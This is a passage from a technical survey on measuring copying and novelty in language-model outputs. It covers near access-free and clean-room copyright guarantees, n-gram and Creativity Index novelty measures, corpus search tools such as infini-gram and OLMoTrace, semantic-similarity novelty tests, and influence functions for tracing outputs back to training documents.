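A safe model for every copyrighted work would be hopelessly expensive, but Vyas and colleagues found that two models are enough if each work appears in only one training document. They split the training data into halves and train a model on each. For every possible output they take the smaller of the two probabilities, then rescale so that the total is 1. In this example each model has memorised one poem and recites it half the time, and otherwise the two behave identically:

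| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A (only in half 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poem B (only in half 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model never outputs either poem. Its other outputs are twice as probable as under either half-model, so $k$ is 1 bit. In general, $k$ is at most $-\log_2(1-d)$, where $d$ is the share of probability on which the two half-models differ (0.5 here).

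As a test, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a standard set of 50,000 small images. An ordinary diffusion model trained on the result reproduced both. They then discarded any output that was more than 2^500 times as probable under this model as under one of two models each trained on half the data. This filter removed only 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples was a copy. An exact copy of such an image takes about 7,700 bits to specify, so a limit of 500 bits still makes an exact copy practically impossible. The limit is less informative about pictures that are merely similar.

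They also combined two language models of 350 million parameters. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either model alone, with an average $k$ of 0.23 bits per token, while a token carried about 3.2 bits of information. Over 100 tokens, that would be 23 bits out of 320. But these are averages, and the two models disagree most on passages that one of them has memorised.

### Leaks and clean rooms

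Cohen (2026) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can still reveal its training data word for word. One weakness is that the limit, $k$, applies to each prompt separately. For example, a model might answer every prompt with 0 or 1, while the safe model tosses a fair coin. When prompt 57 asks for the 57th bit of a copyrighted novel, the model gives the right bit with probability 0.536. That is only 1.07 times the safe model's 0.5, so $k$ is 0.1. But anyone who repeats the prompt a few thousand times and takes the majority answer will almost certainly learn the bit, and can then do the same for the next one.

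The other weakness is in the rescaling. Suppose model 1 always responds to a plain summary of Poem A's ideas with the poem itself, and model 2, which never trained on the poem, writes it with probability 2^−40. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2^−40 for the poem and 0 for everything else, so rescaling raises the poem's probability to 1. The user then receives the whole poem without having typed anything protected. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $k$ for that prompt is 40 bits and the theorem's limit on the poem's probability is 2^40 × 2^−40 = 1.

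Cohen built these models to leak and acknowledges that near access-freeness may work well in many natural settings. But there is some experimental evidence against it. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, whose attack Cohen reviews, repeatedly prompted a protected image model with a picture's original caption and kept the closest match. This raised the chance of an infringing image from 0.40% to 13.64%. Their version of the filter differed from the original, so the result is only suggestive.

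Cohen's own definition starts from clean-room design, in which engineers work from a description of a product without seeing it, much as Altai's eight programmers did. The definition compares a user's chance of copying with the real model to the same user's chance in a "clean room", where the model's training corpus lacks the copyrighted work and everything derived from it. It covers everything the user does with the model, over any number of prompts. A training method is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every user whose chance of copying in the clean room is at most $\beta$ has at most a $\kappa$ chance of copying with the real model.

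Cohen showed that differentially private training meets this definition. Such training limits how far any one document can change the resulting model, by a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon}$. No copyrighted work may lie behind more than one document in the corpus, and if $N$ works are represented there, the risk is roughly

$$\kappa\approx e^{\varepsilon}N\beta$$

With $\varepsilon=5$ and $N=200{,}000$, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who would accept a one-in-ten risk therefore needs a $\beta$ of about 3×10^−9. Cohen's illustration gives 10^−6, which doesn't follow from the formula. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve between 10^−6 and 10^−9, so the guarantee covers the toast only if the user is near the low end of that range. The multiplier is probably too high, since most of the 200,000 works have nothing to do with weddings. The condition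 on the corpus is a bigger obstacle, and Cohen calls it hopeless for the training data of a large general-purpose model.

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that near access-freeness gets the law wrong, because a defendant who copied can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that near access-freeness would fail as a defence, and thinks it helps only by making similar outputs rare.

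### Scoring how typical a work is

Judges use experience and argument to filter out stock elements. A generative model has trained on a large share of what people have made, so its outputs might show what is stock. Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) make the legal case for this in *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal*. The more often a feature occurs in the training data, the more readily a model uses it, and copyright gives widely used features little or no protection. A US court once let a company copy the line "You've Got to Stand for Something" from a song because the line had become a cliché.

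Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, turn the idea into a formula. To score a work $c$, they give a model a prompt $x$ that sets the baseline, draw $n$ samples $y_i$ and average the distances $d$ from the work to the samples:

$$\text{originality}(c\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d(c,y_i)$$

The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings. A picture of Mickey Mouse should score high against the prompt "a mouse", since most drawings of mice look nothing like him. In a test on one picture of Mario and one of Winnie the Pooh, both tended to score higher than the model's typical outputs, especially for vague prompts such as "a mustachioed character", and the scores fell as the prompts described the characters more closely. The scores moved in the expected direction, though the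 test covered only two pictures.

The score can fail when the model's associations are distorted. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that the model strongly associated the phrase "Italian plumber" with Mario, and Mario looks generic when compared with a baseline made up mostly of Marios. Hacohen and colleagues accept that their approach works only if the training data reflect the culture. Frequency alone can't distinguish a convention that thousands of artists share from one famous picture that thousands of websites have copied.

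### What carries over to scientific ideas

Comparing results with and without a source is also useful outside copyright. The leak-detection method in the previous section uses a noise-cancelling microphone, an idea from a paper on heartbeats. If a model proposes the microphone in 8% of runs, and an otherwise identical model trained without that paper proposes it in 0.5%, the paper made the idea sixteen times as likely, which is 4 bits of help. Training a second large model for every suspected source is too expensive. Influence estimates approximate the comparison with less computation, and researchers can also withhold a whole body of knowledge from training.

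But a low figure doesn't show that an idea is new. If hundreds of gardening websites recommend coffee grounds against slugs, removing one of them from the training data will hardly change how often a model gives this advice, even though the advice is old. The copyright methods avoid this problem by requiring that each work appear in only one place. That is hard to ensure for a poem and much harder for an idea, which review articles and textbooks restate in other words. To test an idea this way, an evaluator would have to remove every document that contains it.

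Copyright's practice of filtering out routine elements also applies to measuring novelty. Two research proposals may overlap heavily because both describe a control group and a standard statistical test, so an evaluator should set those elements aside before comparing the proposals. Samples from a model can suggest which elements are routine, though the caveat about Mario applies here too.

Copyright's list of things to filter out doesn't carry over. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, methods and discoveries from protection, and these are what a scientist wants to compare. A model trained on the gardening journal could reword the journal's sentence about slugs without infringing copyright, even though the claim and the evidence would still be the journal's. Independent creation also counts for less in science. Although the second poet gets a copyright, a chemist who unknowingly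 repeats a published synthesis has not discovered anything new to chemistry.

An evaluator can still use *Altai*'s procedure by changing what it filters out. The evaluator removes the wording and anything standard in the field, and keeps the remaining claims and techniques. Water engineers already use two sensors and calculate the position from the delay, so the evaluator should search earlier work for the remaining part of the leak method, the separate microphone.

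## Searching the training corpus for the same words

The simplest way to search a training corpus is to compare only wording, without first removing unprotected material as copyright analysis does. The usual measure is n-gram novelty, the share of an output's n-grams that appear nowhere in the corpus, and the result depends heavily on n.

Suppose the corpus has only two sentences, "Coffee grounds spread around lettuce keep slugs away" and "Gardeners spread straw around strawberries to keep snails away". A model then writes "Coffee grounds spread around strawberries keep snails away".

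| n | n-grams in the output | Absent from the corpus | n-gram novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 ("strawberries keep") | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs, so a corpus of a trillion words probably contains nearly every pair anyone would want to write. The number of possible runs multiplies with each added word, so longer runs are less likely to appear in the corpus. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, assume that 90% of tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among three or four equally likely continuations. On that assumption, almost every run of 23 or more tokens should be new, even relative to the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens.

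In nearly any text, whether written by a person or a model, most 2-grams appear in the training corpus and most 20-grams don't. A model's percentage of new n-grams is therefore informative only when compared with the percentage for human writing of the same kind that isn't in the corpus.

### Making a trillion tokens searchable

Reading the whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index in advance. One common index is the suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. To count how often "an" occurs, a program finds the block of endings that start with "an" (ana and anana) and gets 2. It can find the block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 40 steps for a trillion entries.

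In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four public corpora totaling about 5 trillion tokens. Each token takes 7 bytes, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting an n-gram of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Merrill and colleagues' tool, Rusty-DAWG, instead uses an automaton, a network of states joined by arrows labelled with tokens. The program reads the output one token at a time and follows the matching arrow. If there is none, it moves to a state for a shorter run of the preceding tokens. In this way it finds, for each token, the longest run ending there that also occurs in the corpus. The search time doesn't grow with the size of the corpus, but the index needs 29 bytes per token of the corpus.

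Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, instead saved space by accepting slower searches. They compressed the text, kept only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and recalculated the others when needed. The index is 44% of the size of the text, and queries take seconds. They indexed 46 terabytes of text this way, including three web crawls from early 2025.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a suffix array to compare whole answers from OLMo 2 with the model's full training data, 4.6 trillion tokens published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. The tool finds the longest match that starts at each token of the answer. This takes one lookup per token, because the entries that share most of their beginning with the rest of the answer are next to the place where it would fit in the sorted list. The tool then drops any match that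 lies inside a longer one, keeps the least probable of the rest (those that are long or contain rare words) and fetches up to ten documents for each. Processing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

In one example, OLMo correctly solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found a word-for-word match in the training data for one line of the calculation, which states that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have learned to write the line from that text, but anyone solving the problem correctly might write it the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output.

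An index can also measure how surprising a passage is, without a fixed n. For each word $w$, the program takes the longest run $c$ of immediately preceding words that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and calculates

$$P_\infty(w)=\frac{\text{count}(c\,w)}{\text{count}(c)}$$

If the words before a given word never appear together in the corpus, the program shortens that context until it finds a match, which is called backoff. Suppose an output reads "my slugs hate coffee grounds", and the corpus contains "hate coffee" 400 times but never "slugs hate coffee". If "grounds" follows "hate coffee" in 2 of those 400 cases, it gets a probability of 0.005. Perplexity combines the probabilities of a passage into one score, the inverse of their geometric mean. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.005 have a perplexity of about 16, so on average each was as hard to predict as a pick from 16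 equally likely words. A word that never follows its context in the corpus gets a probability of zero, which makes perplexity infinite. Infini-gram avoided this by blending the estimate with a neural model's.

### How much models copy

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*. They tested four models, the largest being GPT-2. They prompted each model with 1,000 passages from held-out text, had it write about 1,000 words after each, and compared the result with the human continuation. The models picked each word from their 40 most likely candidates, a common setting at the time. In the three models trained on Wikipedia, 2% to 3% of the word pairs were new, meaning absent from the training data, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word runs, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models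 and 31% for the human text. For runs longer than six words, the models' text was slightly more novel than the human text, although GPT-2 occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

Merrill and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. In the largest model's output, 8% of token pairs were new, compared with 5% in human text. For 10-token sequences, 93% of the model's were new, compared with 98% in human text.

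Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in set-up. Merrill and colleagues let Pythia draw from all its candidate words, including very unlikely ones. When McCoy and colleagues did the same, their models' short n-grams were also novel more often than those in human text. The human baselines differed too. Held-out text from a web corpus often overlaps with the training set, and in the Pile a quarter of held-out documents shared a 50-token run with it. Merrill and colleagues therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date. Overlap in the baseline makes human text look less novel, and may have made the models in the earlier study look more novel by comparison.

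Larger Pythia models copied more from their training data. The longest match ending at each token averaged 4.2 tokens in the smallest model and rose to 6.2 in the largest, compared with 4.7 in human Reddit posts. Many of the long matches were software licences and standard code. One 64-token stretch of the Apache licence occurs 45,000 times in the Pile, the models' training corpus.

These models were writing freely or continuing a passage, which is not how most people use a chatbot. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a film review, to commercial and open-weight models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They didn't have the training data, so they searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They measured the share of each answer's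 characters in runs of at least 50 characters (eight or nine words) found verbatim in that text. The average ranged from about 7% for Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. It was over 27% for encyclopedia-style requests and far lower for stories.

People writing on similar tasks had a median overlap with the web text of zero, but their average on film reviews was over 7% because some reviewers plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped by 80% or more, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

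Matches of 50 characters or more can be either copied text or common phrases. Some matches were distinctive, but others were phrases that two people might write independently, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Models reproduced nearly twice as much text when writing about news events from before their training cutoff as when writing about later ones, so memorization accounts for some of the overlap.

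*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used a stricter threshold of 50 tokens. Sentences that weren't in the training data still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and one shared a run of 49, so shorter matches can be chance. The paper tested three open models, the largest being OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, and checked every output against the complete training corpora. The ranges below cover four pairings of model and corpus.

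| What the model received | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence close to the training data but not in it | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% comes from OLMo 3, and most of the matches inspected there were coding exercises and code. The copying rate depends on the prompt, so a model has no single rate. All three were base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Barmina and colleagues caution against applying the figures to chatbots.

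### The Creativity Index

An n-gram percentage doesn't distinguish a text with a few new words from one stitched together out of long borrowed snippets, since both have new n-grams at the seams. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, proposed a score for how much of a text one could rebuild from snippets on the web. For a minimum length $L$, they count the words that lie outside every matching run of $L$ or more words:

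$$\text{uniq}(x,L)=\frac{\text{words of }x\text{ outside all such runs}}{\text{all words of }x}$$

The Creativity Index is the sum of this share over a range of lengths. In the snail sentence, the corpus contains "coffee grounds spread around" and "keep snails away". At $L=3$ only "strawberries" lies outside a match, so the share is 1/8. At $L=4$ it is 4/8, and at $L=5$ it is 1, so the sum over these lengths is 1.625. The researchers' search program also accepts near-verbatim matches, where the words differ but are close in meaning.

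"AI as Humanity's Salieri" compared novels, poems and speeches by humans and language models with 900 million web documents, after removing documents that copied or quoted the human texts. A text scored higher when less of its wording appeared in those documents. Counting only exact matches, the human texts scored 66.2% higher than the models' on average. The gap was widest for speeches (115.3%) and narrowest for poems (31.1%). Instructions to be bold or original barely changed ChatGPT's score. Training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by an average of 30.1% for exact matches but only 8.9% when near matches also counted, so the training seems to have reduced variety in phrasing more than in content.

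The human texts were by professional or famous writers, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap doesn't show that models are less original than most people. GPT-4's score is also hard to interpret. Its training data were newer than the web corpus and partly private, which would have inflated its score. The researchers therefore had three other models write a substitute corpus. Novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4 against that corpus, but this mainly shows that GPT-4's writing resembles other models' writing more than novelists' writing does. Two models can share a style without either having copied the passage.

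### Do new n-grams make good writing?

The Creativity Index treats rare wording as a sign of creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested this assumption with 26 professional writers. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the New Yorker and summarised each in one sentence. OLMo and OLMo 2 then each wrote 25 new passages from the summaries, in the style of the original authors. These models were suitable because their training corpora are public, and the researchers checked that the human passages weren't in them.

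The researchers split the passages into short expressions and highlighted about half of them. Three writers read each passage closely and judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, made sense in context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. Writers could also mark creative expressions that the researchers hadn't highlighted. The researchers collected 8,618 judgements of 2,783 different expressions, including those from a small follow-up on newer models. They then compared the judgements with each expression's backoff perplexity.

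Rare wording predicted creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. But writers judged expressions in the most novel quarter not creative about 91% of the time. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, and 8% were in the lowest quarter.

The 91% is partly due to how rare creative expressions were. Writers rated only 7% of the highlighted expressions as novel, so even a good predictor would often pick expressions that most writers considered ordinary. The score still can't be used to find creative phrases, because about nine in ten of its picks would be wrong.

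Some of those picks were nonsense. OLMo wrote of someone who "stitched the frayed edges of cloaks and ragged seams of fear", and GPT-5, in the follow-up, described "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Both probably score well because few people would write them. In OLMo's and OLMo 2's passages, the rarer the wording, the less likely an expression was to make sense in context. Human passages showed no such relationship, presumably because a novelist who writes a strange phrase usually has a reason for it. McCoy and colleagues had also found that every setting that made their models' text more novel made it worse, as measured by another model's perplexity.

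Other expressions were creative even though they used common words in a common order. Writers praised "Even when you're here, you're not here" for showing a narrator's emotional distance. Its n-grams are ordinary, but the line works because of its place in the story, which n-gram counts don't measure.

In the follow-up, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each, and the odds of an expression being judged creative were about half as high for the models as for humans. The study is small, and the perplexity scores were less precise because neither model's corpus is public. Saakyan and colleagues also compared the Creativity Index with GPT-5 as a judge, on 450 comparisons for which they had experts' preferences. Both predicted the preferences, GPT-5 slightly better, and adding the index to GPT-5's score did not significantly improve the predictions.

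None of this weakens n-gram novelty as a test for verbatim copying, because the writers judged whether a phrase felt fresh to them, and a phrase can feel fresh even if the corpus contains it. The problem comes when an evaluator treats new wording as evidence of a new or worthwhile idea.

### Rewording

Exact matching overrates the novelty of paraphrased text, as it does with nonsense. In computer code, even trivial changes are enough. If a model copies a function but renames the variables "price" and "quantity" to "cost" and "count", each change breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely include a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on how highly it ranked the true source,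 because the renamed variables split the query into short fragments that many other documents share.

Looser searches find some of these matches. When Lu and colleagues counted near matches as well as exact ones, the gap between human writing and OLMo's grew from 3.7% to 16.3% for matches of at least 11 words. Much of the model's apparently new wording was close to text on the web. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) introduces a tool that searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and allows for replaced, added or missing words. The tool found test questions in training corpora that exact searches had missed.

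But these tools still need the two passages to have roughly the same structure, so they would probably miss the reworded sentence about slugs and spent coffee. Finding it requires embeddings of whole passages.

### Searching without the corpus

The main practical obstacle is access to the training data. Companies that build the most capable models don't publish their training corpora, and the developers of most open-weight models release the parameters but not the data. Even with the data, searching it takes a lot of computation. Barmina and colleagues used 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time just to index OLMo 3's corpus.

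A search of the pre-training corpus would also be incomplete, because chatbots go through post-training on worked solutions, dialogues and human preferences, and companies rarely release this material. Even a small amount of it can matter. Only 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches (about 0.03%) come from post-training, but the tool found the line about 210 combinations there.

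Some models also search the web while answering. OLMoTrace looks for sources after the model has finished, whereas a service such as Perplexity fetches pages first and has the model write from them. The answer can then copy a page that isn't in any training corpus. To rule this out, an evaluator needs a record of the pages the model opened, or has to turn off web access for the test.

When a training corpus is closed, researchers usually search a large copy of the public web instead. A match with an earlier page shows that the wording had already been published. Such a copy also allows rough comparisons, as in Aerni and colleagues' study, which searched for matches to human and model texts in the same way. The size of the web is becoming less of a limit. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public archive of about a petabyte of web text, would take 1,200 days on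 one machine, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines.

An evaluator can check whether a model copied one particular document without searching a corpus. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had GPT models up to GPT-6-sol write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. It counted the runs of 8 and 13 words that each generated paper shared with the body of the original, excluding any that appeared in the abstract. The overlap with an unrelated paper was similar, so the models weren't reciting the originals, although some of the originals were probably in their training data. This check can't detect copying from any other paper.

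Finding no match on the web is much weaker evidence that a passage is new, because the model may have trained on licensed books, private data or pages newer than the copy of the web being searched. Aerni and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound. These gaps also bias comparisons between models. If one company licenses a publisher's archive and another uses only the open web, a web search can miss text that the first company's model copies from the archive, so that model may look more original.

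## Searching by meaning and tracing influence

The reworded slug sentence shares no run of three words with the gardening journal, so finding its source requires a search by meaning. In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ran such a search over the public pretraining corpora of two families of small language models, SmolLM and SmolLM2. They looked for outputs that resemble nothing in the corpus and counted those as new, whereas most research on tracing outputs looks for their source documents.

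### From passages to a ratio

The test has four steps:

1. Cut the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 50, and compute an embedding of every chunk with a compact model called GIST.
2. Compute an embedding of the model's output and retrieve the 100 chunks with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Cut the output and the retrieved chunks into pieces of equal length, between 50 and 500 tokens, and compare them with a second model, ColBERTv2, which gives every token its own embedding.
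4. Divide each score by the number of tokens, and then by the average score of human-written text that is not in the corpus.

The first search is fast but crude, because a single embedding represents a whole chunk. ColBERTv2 is slower but more detailed. For each token in the output, it finds the most similar token in the retrieved passage, then adds up these similarities.

Suppose a model writes "spent coffee deters slugs" and the search retrieves the journal's sentence. "Coffee" and "slugs" appear in both sentences and score about 1 each. "Spent" is closest to "grounds" and scores perhaps 0.6, and "deters" is closest to "away" and scores 0.8. The total is 3.4, or 0.85 per token. If human writing about gardens averages 0.68 against its own closest passages, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.68 = 1.25. For a longer output, the final figure is the median over its pieces.

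Dividing by a human score is necessary because even text known to be absent from the corpus resembles something in it, to a degree that depends on subject and length. A ratio below 1 means that the output is less similar to the corpus than the human text is. It doesn't show that nobody has written the same thing before, since the human text may itself repeat familiar things.

Embedding the two corpora took about 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. After that, scoring both model families on one benchmark took about an hour and a half.

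### What the test found in two small model families

The latest version of the paper, retitled *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (2026), reports some different results. For example, the models' rewritten texts were about as similar to the corpus as human writing in the first version, but less similar in the latest.

For open-ended writing, the human baseline was 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers. When the models continued one of these documents from its first 1,000 tokens, their text scored close to 1. When they wrote without a prompt, their text was more similar to the corpus at nearly every length, though less so as it got longer. A human opening steers the model towards a particular topic, and without one the model probably writes what is typical of its corpus. This fits Barmina and colleagues' finding that models sometimes copy far more without a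 prompt.

Scores also depended on the task. Correct answers to school mathematics problems scored near 1, because there are few ways to write out a correct solution. Rewritten texts and answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored lower.

In these benchmark tests, Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers, or rewrites that overlapped enough with a reference text, because nonsense, which resembles nothing in the corpus, would otherwise count as highly novel. Among SmolLM2's base models, however, the one with 1.7 billion parameters contributed 394 correct mathematics answers and the one with 360 million only 40, presumably to easier questions, so the two models were not compared on the same questions.

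With that caveat, the smaller SmolLM2 models looked more novel than the larger ones on most of the benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that larger models memorise more, as Merrill and colleagues found for exact wording. If so, the smaller models score as more novel because they have retained less of their corpus to repeat, not because they are more inventive. However, the pattern was inconsistent in the older SmolLM family, and the statistical tests on SmolLM2's unprompted text suggest the opposite at most lengths.

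Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers, made SmolLM2's answers less similar to the corpus on all three benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that instruction tuning teaches models to answer in more varied ways. But the index covers only the pretraining corpus. When asked how many people were in its family, the larger SmolLM2 base model said it had no comment and scored 4.18, while the instruction-tuned version explained that it was an AI without personal experiences and scored 0.52. The second answer is a stock reply that the model learned during instruction tuning, so it is new only relative to the pretraining corpus.

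Scores for single outputs are noisy. Two answers to a problem about a car, one from the base model and one from the tuned model, contained the same calculations in almost the same words but scored 1.31 and 0.73. The printed examples that scored above 4 are only a few words long, which suggests that dividing by the number of tokens doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Davydov and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare groups of outputs and warn against using them to identify copied content.

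### When the search finds nothing

The similarity score can be low because the idea is missing from the corpus or because the search failed to find it. Chunking can cause the search to miss an idea. If an article about growing lettuce mentions coffee grounds only in its last sentence, the chunk's embedding will mostly represent lettuce.

Davydov and colleagues tested whether a sentence's position in a chunk affects how well a search finds it. They took one sentence from each of 9,518 documents, cut the documents at different places and searched for the sentence. The chunk containing it usually ranked first, and ranked about one place lower on average when the sentence came at the end. But the query was a verbatim sentence and the competing chunks came from the same document, so the task was much easier than finding a paraphrase in a whole corpus.

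They also checked whether 100 candidates were enough. The passage that ColBERTv2 ranked first usually came from the top 20 of the initial search and rarely from the last ten, so a somewhat longer list would change little. But the initial search could still have ranked a match 5,000th because the match was in another language or used another field's vocabulary.

The choice of human baseline also affects the results. When the researchers replaced TruthfulQA's reference answers with other approved answers, the scale changed and two instruction-tuned models swapped places, although the main conclusions held.

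An evaluator who wants to treat "no match" as evidence that an output has no source in the corpus needs to know how often the search misses real matches. The evaluator could test this by paraphrasing passages known to be in the corpus, preferably into another style or language, and counting how many the search recovers. If it recovers 60%, a failed search is fairly weak evidence about any single output.

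### Estimating the effect of one document

A successful search also doesn't show whether the model learned its advice about coffee grounds from the journal's article or in another way. The direct test is to compare the model with one trained without the article, as in near access-freeness in copyright, but this takes too much computation to repeat for every document.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

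$$I(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $f$ is the log-probability of the output, and $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on training document $x$, which measures how badly the model predicts it. The gradient $\nabla$ lists how much each quantity changes when each parameter rises slightly. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus rises as the parameters change. A positive result means the document made the output more likely.

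For example, a model with one parameter predicts how many leaves a lettuce loses to slugs. It trains on ten lettuces, nine that lost 5 leaves and one that lost 15. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 6. The gradient for the unusual lettuce is 6 − 15 = −9 and $H$ is 1, so the prediction rises by 9 per unit of extra weight on that lettuce. Each lettuce has a weight of 1/10, so removing this one should lower the prediction by about 0.9. Retraining on the other nine lowers it by exactly 1, to 5.

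For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training a large model before it gets there.

### Procedures or stored answers

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 50 billion parameters. They found that larger models drew on documents more abstractly related to the output. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the method to ask whether models reason by retrieving stored answers.

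One study tested two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions, even though the numbers differed. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly did not show the shared influence seen in the slope questions.

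The researchers then looked for the answers themselves among the 500 most influential documents:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model's answer included a formula or code for calculating a slope. An individual document usually had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

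An answer to a sum that appears nowhere in the corpus would be a new claim reached by an old technique. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many similar documents. They note that documents with the full answers might lie outside their sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens. But they point out that the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and that these documents did not rank in the top 500 for influence. They also left out the fine-tuning data and tested only simple mathematics.

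### Documents that state a fact and documents that move the model

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) directly compared influence with resemblance in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and traced 5,415 facts through its entire training corpus of 160 billion tokens. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with a keyword search, with embeddings and with TrackStar, their own influence method.

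They scored the passages in two ways. The first score was the mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that stated the fact, which is 1 if that passage always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. For the second score, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Search method | Rank score for stating the fact | Rise in the answer's probability |
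|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Embeddings (Gecko) | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Influence (TrackStar) | 0.338 | 2.11% |

The passages that influenced the model most were not the ones that stated the fact most clearly. TrackStar's top-ranked passage for the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Other highly ranked passages mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, or supported a guess, like guessing a person's nationality from their name. Some were irrelevant, such as a podcast listing ranked highly for the claim that Cadillac began in Detroit.

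The second score somewhat favours TrackStar, because it measures the effect of a gradient step and TrackStar selects passages by their gradients. The score also measures the effect of one more training step on a finished model, so a passage may have little effect even if the model learned a fact from it early in training. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the facts more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the two kinds of tracing may agree better in today's much larger models.

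### Checking by retraining

Since 2025, researchers have tested these inferences by changing the training data and retraining. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of OLMo 2's pretraining after replacing the documents that best matched test questions the model had learned to answer during those stretches.

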